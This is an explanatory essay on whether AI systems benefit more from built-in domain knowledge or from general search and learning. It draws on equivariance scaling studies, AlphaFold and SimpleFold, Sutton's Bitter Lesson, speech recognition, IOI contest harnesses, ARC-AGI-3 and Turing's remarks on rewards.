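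They also argue that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, even in domains they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained convolutional networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks generalised, although neighbouring "pixels" had no spatial relation to each other. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate. Even untrained language models with random parameters had this bias.

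A standard result shows why simplicity helps. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the trained model and n is the number of training examples. With K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.059. A model that gets 3% of its training cases wrong will then very probably get no more than about 9% of new cases wrong. If the model needs 100,000 bits, the last term rises to 0.59 and the guarantee is almost worthless. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular domain, though it does assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases.

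A preference for simplicity can therefore make learning possible in many domains at once, but it does not always identify the right answer. For example, the two explanations of the two-switch lamp are about equally short, and which is shorter depends on the programming language. The formula also does not compare a general learner with one that starts from more specific, correct knowledge and may need far fewer examples.

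### Trading knowledge for data

Rotating and reflecting a Go position produces eight versions of it, or fewer if the position is symmetrical. All of them have the same likely winner, and their best moves are in corresponding places. A developer who knows this can turn one training example into as many as eight. These are less useful for training than eight positions from different games, because they all contain the same strategic lesson.

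The developer can supply this knowledge in two ways. In data augmentation, the training examples include rotated copies, and the network learns from them to treat the copies alike. The alternative is an equivariant network, whose architecture guarantees that

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the chosen set. In Go, rotating the board and then computing the move probabilities gives the same result as computing the probabilities and then rotating them. This holds exactly, and it holds before any training.

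Molecules offer more scope for building in knowledge of symmetry than Go does, because a molecule in space has infinitely many orientations, while a Go board has eight. The molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. But developers have to get the symmetry right. If they rotate a scene of falling objects, for example, they also have to rotate the direction of gravity, or the objects in the new scene will fall sideways.

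### Experiments on built-in symmetry

If building in symmetry mainly reduces the data a model needs, it might stop helping once data and computing power are plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Each model received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict where every corner point would be a moment later. Individual training runs used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

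With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's at every amount of computation. The error fell in proportion to C^−0.268 for the standard model and C^−0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of operations. The exponents' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the results don't clearly show that the gap grows or shrinks with scale. At the standard model's rate of improvement, halving its error would take about 13 times as much computation.

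Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data from about 370 examples to about 37 million. The equivariant model's advantage was much larger when data were scarce. However, the standard model did as well with data augmentation, which meant going through a small data set thousands of times with the scenes in new orientations on each pass.

The thirteenfold saving is in counted operations, which can differ a good deal from training time. Some models took up to ten times longer to train than others with the same count, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the saving could disappear in practice. The largest compute budget was also only a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time. The standard model also had knowledge of the task built in, since the developers gave both models information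 about which surfaces belonged to the same object and made both move each object as a rigid whole. In early tests, enforcing rigidity improved the results substantially. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more piece of physics to a system that already contains several.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples and measured how quickly the error fell with computation. The networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise obtain from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The last column of the table follows from the exponent.

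| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | about 6 times |

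Here the advantage of built-in geometry grows with scale, even with data augmentation. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but its exponent stayed at about 0.14 and the network fell further and further behind eSEN. An extra loss term that penalised violations of symmetry did not improve the exponent either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover, contrary to the usual reading of Sutton's bitter lesson.

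However, symmetry alone cannot explain these results. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. A version of eSEN with more detailed geometric features improved faster than a simpler version with the same symmetry. Much of the benefit seems to come from how precisely a network can describe the arrangement of atoms. Brehmer and colleagues had tested standard transformers, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left them out because training became unstable as the models grew. All their models had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the experiment does not show whether the trend continues at industrial scale.

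Evidence from materials research is also mixed. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025), NequIP, an early equivariant model, greatly reduced the data needed to predict the energies of atomic systems. Yet the same paper describes EScAIP, which does not strictly enforce rotational symmetry, as the state of the art for such predictions. Built-in symmetry helps when data are scarce. When data are abundant, whether it helps seems to depend on the task, the rest of the architecture and how efficiently the software runs.

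### What protein models dropped and kept

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) attribute the system's accuracy partly to the biological, physical and geometric knowledge in its design.

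The biological knowledge is mostly about evolution. AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, the residues there are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. For any three residues, no distance can be longer than the other two combined, so "triangle updates" revise the entry for residues i and j using the entries for i and k and for k and j.

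The last part of the network, the structure module, gives each residue a position and an orientation. Its calculations are equivariant, so rotating the whole protein rotates the prediction without otherwise changing it. Late in training, a penalty discourages chemically impossible bonds. But Jumper and colleagues let the module break the chain while it works, even though real residues are joined together, because separate residues are easier to rearrange.

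In CASP14, a blind test of structure prediction in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.)

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs then removed some of this knowledge in AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). They wanted one system for proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and AlphaFold 2's structure module was a poor fit because it was designed around amino acids. They had also noticed that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when they removed most of that module's complexity. AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It has no built-in rotational symmetry and no training penalties for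 impossible bonds. It processes the alignment much more briefly, but the large pair-processing part of the network is mostly unchanged.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessors on single proteins and on proteins bound to each other. Its developers changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the removals, but the removals evidently did not prevent progress. They did have drawbacks. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and in a test on proteins with small molecules, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases, although its input included reference structures with the correct form. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other and tended to predict orderly structure in parts of proteins that have none.

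The developers addressed these errors by adding knowledge back at other stages. They ranked finished predictions by a formula that penalises overlapping atoms and, in the small-molecule test, wrong handedness. To reduce the invented structure, they added training examples predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 still depends on evolutionary data and is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

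*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple, 2025) went further and removed the alignments, the pair table, the triangle updates and the equivariance. The model consists almost entirely of standard transformer layers.

| Knowledge | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Alignment, processed throughout the main network | Alignment, processed briefly | Output of a language model trained on protein sequences |
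| Consistent distances | Pair table with triangle updates | Pair table with triangle updates | Left to training |
| Rotation | Equivariant structure module | Random rotations in training | Random rotations in training |
| Local chemistry | Residue orientations, penalty for impossible bonds | Reference structures as input, penalties when ranking predictions | Reference shapes of the amino acids as input |
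| Training structures | Experimental, plus its own predictions | Experimental, plus predictions by earlier models | About 160,000 experimental, plus up to 9 million predicted |

Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with AlphaFold 2, but not with AlphaFold 3. They used the TM-score, which measures how closely the overall shapes match and equals 1 for a perfect match. On CAMEO22, a set of 183 proteins, SimpleFold averaged 0.837 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.863. The gap was much wider on 70 harder proteins from CASP14, where SimpleFold averaged 0.720 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.845.

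ESMFold, an earlier model, helps show where the loss comes from. Like SimpleFold, it uses a protein language model instead of alignments, but it keeps a pair table. It scored slightly higher than SimpleFold on CAMEO22 (0.853) and slightly lower on CASP14 (0.701). So with enough training data, a model can apparently do without the pair table and lose little accuracy. The alignments seem harder to replace. But using them doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the original RoseTTAFold did and scored only 0.654 on CASP14. They also help little with "orphan" proteins, which have few or no close relatives. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models built on protein language models tend to do better on these.

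SimpleFold has a simple architecture, but it relied on earlier models to learn protein folding. Its language model had already learned from a vast number of protein sequences, which are products of evolution. Nearly all its training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so the geometry built into those systems helped to produce SimpleFold's examples. Similarly, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation probably shaped the scores that trained its first neural network. It remains an open question whether a general-purpose network could reach the same accuracy as SimpleFold from experimental structures alone.

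### How specific the assumptions must be

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner without assumptions cannot be expected to do better than guessing. Researchers have to find out by experiment how specific the assumptions must be, and the answer can change as data and computing power become cheaper.

A simpler architecture does not necessarily require less knowledge from its developers. SimpleFold's developers had to know that a rotated protein is still the same protein before they could rotate their training examples. Mirroring the examples would have been a mistake, because handedness matters in proteins.

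Developers who are unsure whether an assumption holds can train one model with it and one without, then compare the two on examples not used in training. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing between models this way carries little risk of picking one that did well only by chance, even when there are many candidates. This takes less expertise than working out the right assumption in advance, but someone still has to think of assumptions to try and supply test cases with correct answers.

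## Do general methods overtake built-in expertise?

Built-in knowledge still improves some models of proteins and molecules. Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook on reinforcement learning, argues that developers who rely on such knowledge tend to lose in the long run. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases this conclusion on 70 years of AI research. His argument has four premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so developers soon have far more of it than when they started.
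2. Building in human knowledge of a domain helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge may even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that can use more and more computation, above all search and learning.

Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict. But he argues that in practice, researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He therefore wants developers to build in only general methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered about space, objects or symmetries.

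His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Chess is mixed evidence that general methods overtake built-in expertise, because for more than two decades faster search made hand-coded chess knowledge more useful instead of replacing it. Deep Blue evaluated positions with thousands of hand-chosen features, and Stockfish relied on a hand-written evaluation function until 2020.

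### Speech recognition from Harpy to Whisper

Sutton describes a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical and need more computation. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won.

That is a fair summary of the following decades, but not of the 1970s programme. Harpy, the system that met the programme's targets, succeeded by searching efficiently through a great deal of hand-written knowledge. It was built at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1976 it correctly interpreted about 95% of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Its developers had written down a grammar, the pronunciation of each word, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Harpy combined all this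 in one large network and searched it for the path that best matched the recording. The idea of a single network came from Dragon, an earlier hidden Markov system at the same university.

Hidden Markov models took over in the 1980s. A model of this type treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a sound. Each state produces short slices of audio with certain probabilities. Given the audio A, the recogniser looks for the words W that maximise

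P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" a hundred times as often. The product favours "recognise speech" by 50 to 1. The system learns both factors from recordings and text, so nobody has to write a grammar or describe what a vowel looks like in a plot of frequencies.

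Developers still supplied a list of phonemes and a pronunciation dictionary, and converted the audio to a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. Around 2012, they began using deep neural networks to match sounds to states, but usually kept the dictionary. Baidu's Deep Speech, in 2014, used neither phonemes nor a pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, but it still takes in audio converted to the scale based on hearing.

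The history of speech recognition supports Sutton's view of the general direction, since systems improved as developers removed one piece of linguistic knowledge after another. This history fits less well with his picture of two rival camps, because the successful systems of each period combined search or learning with knowledge that the available data could not yet replace. The process took more than forty years and needed a great many people to transcribe speech, though they didn't have to know anything about phonetics.

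### Objections and replies

Computation may not keep getting cheaper. A week after Sutton's essay, Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, which pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing down. He also warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the newest networks. Such companies have compensated for slower progress in chips by buying enormous numbers of them, which keeps their computation growing but does little for a university department or a hospital.

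The claim that built-in knowledge helps only in the short term assumes that data will become plentiful, but in some domains data stay scarce for decades. SimpleFold, for example, made up for a shortage of experimental protein structures by training on predictions from models with more built-in knowledge.

Sutton lists symmetries among the things developers should not build in, but in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments on molecules, the advantage of built-in geometry grew with scale. Built-in knowledge can also limit what a system can do, as AlphaFold 2's structure module did once DeepMind wanted to predict the structures of more than proteins. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay suggested encoding knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. This criterion fits both cases, because the laws of physics are the same for a rotated molecule, while the assumption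 that everything consists of amino acids was true only of AlphaFold 2's original task.

Brooks's main objection is that general methods move human expertise elsewhere rather than removing it. Convolutional networks recognise an object anywhere in an image because people designed them to. These networks lack colour constancy, the human ability to see an object's colour as stable in changing light. Brooks blames this for a failure in which a network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Developers could collect enough labelled images to teach colour constancy, but he calls this "sleight of hand" because people would still be supplying the knowledge through the labels.

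Brooks also thought that making a network learn what convolution provides would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. In 2020, researchers at Google trained a transformer on images cut into small squares, without the usual convolutional layers. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but it matched or beat them after training on 300 million, and with less computation. Brooks was therefore wrong about the computation, but he was right that the human work does not disappear, since someone had to assemble 300 million labelled images. Labelling is easier to scale than rule-writing, though, because a person can label a stop sign without being able to explain how they recognised it.

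Search and learning also depend on data and feedback. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, gives two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a domain. The underlying model must have enough knowledge of the domain, and the domain must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The paper adds that collecting the knowledge and building the means of checking are both expensive. A computer can play and score millions of games of Go for little more than the cost of electricity, but a trial of a new drug can take years and can't be repeated millions of times. MuZero's learned model does not solve this problem, because learning it took an enormous number of games.

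Sutton's choice of cases makes his pattern look more universal than it may be. In all four, developers could get exact scores or plenty of human labels, and the general method succeeded. The cases therefore don't show how often researchers tried a general method and failed.

### What wins eventually and what to build now

Samuel chose to build a checkers program rather than a general-purpose learning machine. The general approach overtook his decades later, but he had a working program within a few years.

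A rough calculation suggests that general methods may take years to overtake built-in expertise. In the simulated collisions that Brehmer and colleagues studied, a model without built-in symmetry needed about 13 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, a developer who leaves the symmetry out has to wait more than seven years to get that accuracy for the same money. A company with a two-year project should consider building it in. A laboratory planning a series of ever larger models has more reason to follow Sutton and leave it out, especially if it would be hard to remove later.

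The choice also depends on the purpose of the work. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) points out that many researchers want to learn about the nature of intelligence as well as beat the best existing results. They may learn little from a system that only performs well.

### Hand-made strategies in programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem's points are divided among several subtasks, such as versions with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

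OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two systems that attempted the 2024 problems. The company took its reasoning model o1, gave it further reinforcement learning on programming problems, and added a hand-made procedure for choosing what to submit. The result, o1-ioi, took part under the same conditions as the human contestants. Its procedure had five steps:

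1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write generators of random test inputs, along with validators that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. Keep inputs that at least 75% of the validators accept, until there are 256.
3. Run every program on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
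4. Rank the clusters with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. The developers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. Submit programs from the best clusters in turn, beginning with the hardest subtask. Once a subtask is solved, discard programs for larger subtasks that disagree with its solution.

The procedure contains knowledge about the contest's scoring and about testing programs in general. It contains nothing about algorithms, such as how to find the shortest route through a network, so that knowledge had to come from the model.

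The o1-ioi system scored 213 points, better than about half of the contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned an average of 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, it scored 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The model had therefore written many good programs that the procedure did not select.

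OpenAI later ran o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems. It gave o3 each problem whole, collected 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64 points. In training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it would write a slow but simple program for a problem and compare its outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit.

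*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that the hand-made pipeline had become unnecessary. o3 did win gold without it, but the scores don't show how much the pipeline helped, because o3 had also received more reinforcement learning and newer training data. OpenAI did not report o3's score with the old pipeline, which might have been higher. The pipeline's effect is clearer in results from the contest website Codeforces, where the same model was tested with and without it. The fine-tuned o1 model had a rating of 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2,092, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214, so most of the gain came from the simplest step. o3 was rated 2,724.

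*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing from the same set of programs. The NVIDIA team had gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 contest. Random choice scored 300.10. A procedure much like o1-ioi's, with a tournament in which the model compared programs in pairs, scored 446.75, enough for gold. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, similar to the rule OpenAI used for o3, scored 277.36, less than random choice. So even a very simple selection rule may work poorly with models other than the one people devised it for.

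In 2026, NVIDIA built a system specifically for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report that it scored 535.4 of 600 points on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits as contestants on time, submissions and internet access. The IOI did not supervise the run or count it in the official ranking. NVIDIA also used up to 760 of its processors at once, so the system and the human contestants had equal time and submissions but not equal computing power.

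| System | Contest | Programs submitted per problem | Points | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 50 at random | 156 (average) | about 360 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 50 chosen by the hand-made procedure | 213 | about 360 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 without selection | 362.14 | about 360 |
| o3 | 2024 | 50 with the most computation | 395.64 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 50 at random | 300.10 | 438.3 |
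| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 50 chosen by clustering and tournament | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| NVIDIA, standard procedure | 2026 | 50 in five rounds | 521.72 (average) | 361.12 |
| NVIDIA, live run | 2026 | 50 in five rounds, larger last round | 535.4 | 361.12 |

The problems change every year, so only scores from the same contest are directly comparable.

NVIDIA's developers trained a large language model on a stronger model's worked solutions to contest problems. In each of the first four rounds of the system's work during the contest, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and the software submitted ten that differed from one another. The next prompt included some of the earlier programs, the points earned on each subtask, and instructions to improve on an unsolved subtask. For the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and a script based on the scoring rules ranked them.

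| Part of NVIDIA's system | Where else it would work |
|---|---|
| Writing many answers, choosing varied ones and revising them after feedback | Any task with informative feedback |
| Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions | Any task that a stronger model can do |
| Less precise arithmetic, to write programs 3.7 times faster | Any language model |
| Running programs on generated test inputs | Programming |
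| A collection of 22,000 problems with tests | Programming contests |
| Prompts about subtasks and their scores | The IOI and contests with similar scoring |
| Five rounds of ten submissions | The IOI's limit of 50 |
| Ranking the last round by subtask | The IOI and contests with similar scoring |

The most specialised parts may have contributed little. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard procedure five times, without the special last round, and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so it does not show that the special last round helped. The range also includes scores slightly below the best human's.

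Training on contest problems had a clearer effect. On the 2025 problems, it raised the score of NVIDIA's large model from 45.5% to 59.4% of the points, with a single program per problem. This narrowed the gap with GLM-5.2, the general-purpose model that wrote the worked solutions, but GLM-5.2 still scored higher, at 66.0%. A smaller NVIDIA model improved from 21.7% to 48.5%, overtaking the large model's score before this training, even though the large model has 18 times as many parameters. That is a good reason to specialise for a developer who can only run a small model. NVIDIA faced similar limits, as reinforcement learning on the large model exceeded the team's computing budget.

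In these contests, hand-made selection improved a given model's results, but a better model could improve them more. Developers also handed parts of the work over to the models. OpenAI's researchers had split the problems into subtasks for o1-ioi, while NVIDIA's model saw all the subtasks and chose one to attempt.

### What a harness contributes in ARC-AGI-3

The procedures around o1-ioi and NVIDIA's model are examples of a harness, the code developers put around a model to manage its inputs, memory, tools and submissions. A harness can contain domain knowledge even when the model has to work out everything else itself. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good place to look for such knowledge because its designers tried to keep domain knowledge out.

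ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only basic notions such as lasting objects, simple geometry and gravity. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

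(h / a)²

with h / a capped at 1.15. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and unsolved levels score zero. The often-quoted figure of 100% for humans means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

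When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on a private set of 55 games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the same set with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. These are the best scores with each harness, and they come from different reasoning effort settings. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

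OpenAI had already found a likely reason for the gap when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material (compaction) instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

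The Provider Adapter uses the same two features. Neither contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The difference between Astra's two scores therefore reflects general memory management rather than knowledge of the games. ARC Prize did not test the features separately, so their individual effects on Astra are unknown. People designed these features and OpenAI trained its models to work with them, but this took expertise in engineering rather than in puzzles. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet makes the same distinction. He accepts general settings available to all customers and rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

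Other harnesses did contain knowledge of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation built one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show that such scores can be meaningless. In a test by Agno, which sells software for building agents, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model that had already played the games.

Hand-made strategies gave mixed results. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the others. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the benefits carried over to one new game but not to the other. *ARC-AGI-3* nonetheless takes the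 result as evidence that the benefits of a harness do not carry over to unseen games. ARC Prize noted that the best run of one winning entry for a later prize had all of its extra machinery switched off.

Comparing two harnesses cannot show what Astra learned about such games in training, because both used the same model. Developers could study the format from March 2026 onwards and train on similar puzzles. Something similar had probably happened with the older ARC benchmarks, since Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it.

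The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5. The model's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games but does not prove it.

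High scores are no longer limited to one company's models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Several other models from October and November scored below 6%. These figures may not all be comparable, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from both harnesses.

Astra also wrote game-specific tools of the kind that people had previously written by hand. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code while playing. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another for moving patrols, and it used a further program to check its predictions against what happened. The model, rather than the developers of the harness, supplied the knowledge of the maze. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games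 are much simpler than most real tasks because their rules are deterministic and each has a definite goal.

### Learning the learning rule

People designed the learning rule in all these systems, as they did in TD-Gammon. Sutton wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us", and researchers can apply that idea to the learning rule too.

Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. A reinforcement learning rule takes a system's recent experience and computes targets, the values towards which training should move the system's outputs. In their method, a second neural network computes the targets. The learning process has two levels:

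1. Many agents play different games. Each adjusts its parameters so that its outputs come closer to the targets from the second network.
2. The method measures how much reward the agents earn after these adjustments. It then changes the second network so that agents following its targets will earn more.

The agents choose actions and also make predictions whose meaning no one has specified in advance. The second network can use these predictions to represent whatever is useful for learning. A human designer normally has to decide what an agent should predict, such as the expected final score.

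Oh and colleagues discovered a learning rule by training on 57 Atari games. Agents that used it did better on those games than agents using the leading human-designed rules, including MuZero's. The rule also worked well on sets of games not used to discover it, which suggests that it was not just suited to Atari. Using a larger and more varied set of environments produced a stronger rule.

The discovery was only partial, because people fixed the general form of the rule, in which agents move their outputs towards targets, and gave some of those outputs a set meaning. They also trained the second network with a conventional, human-designed algorithm. The method reduces the expertise built into the learning rule, but someone must still supply the tasks and their rewards, since it depends on many environments that a program can run repeatedly and score automatically.

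## Learning from human records and learning from experience

Developers have one less thing to design when the learning rule is itself learned, but a system can also get domain knowledge from people who had no part in building it. A language model can answer chemistry questions that its developers could not, because chemists wrote some of the text it learned from. Even if its developers supplied no rules of chemistry, the model received a great deal of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had no comparable source because it learned without human games.

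### Pretraining as a source of domain knowledge

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually follows.

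Suppose a textbook states that mixing silver nitrate with salt water produces a white solid, silver chloride. If the model gives "chloride" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "silver", its loss on that word is about 10 bits, compared with 1 bit if the probability is one half. Training on many passages like this one pushes the parameters towards values that encode the chemistry. The developers do not have to know the fact, select it or check it.

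The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so some human knowledge may have reached DeepSeek's model through OpenAI's.

### Turing on rewards and information

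Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested instead writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped this program could start out like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". But he assumed its education would take about as much work as a child's, so teachers would take over much of the work from programmers.

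Turing warned that rewards and punishments could only be part of this education. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

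In modern terms, a win or a loss conveys at most one bit. If a player wins with probability p, the average information in a result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when both results are equally likely, and 0.47 bits when the player wins nine games out of ten.

AlphaGo Zero's longer training run consisted of 29 million games, whose results therefore contained at most 29 million bits. Turing put the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 billion bits, so the results would fill about 1.5% of it. If each token of DeepSeek's training text contained just one bit that the model could not have predicted, the text supplied about 500,000 times as much information as AlphaGo Zero's results. (One bit per token is only an illustration, and most of the text is irrelevant to any particular task.)

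AlphaGo Zero nevertheless learned to play Go better than any human, because the final score was not its only training signal. The score gave the network one number for the whole game, while the tree search used the rules to give it a target probability for every move in each position. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the search ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations over the 4.9 million games of the shorter training run.

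The search adds no information from outside. Its results and the winner of each game follow from the rules, the network's parameters and some random numbers. Turing's limit applies to what a teacher can convey through rewards, not to what a pupil can work out. Someone who can multiply can find the product of two ten-digit numbers without a teacher's help. AlphaGo Zero likewise used a great deal of computation to produce training targets from a short set of rules.

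Turing also wanted teachers to have "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. A programmed simulator of Go and a body of text are both channels of this kind. Developers who cannot write a simulator of chemistry or medicine have a strong reason to use text.

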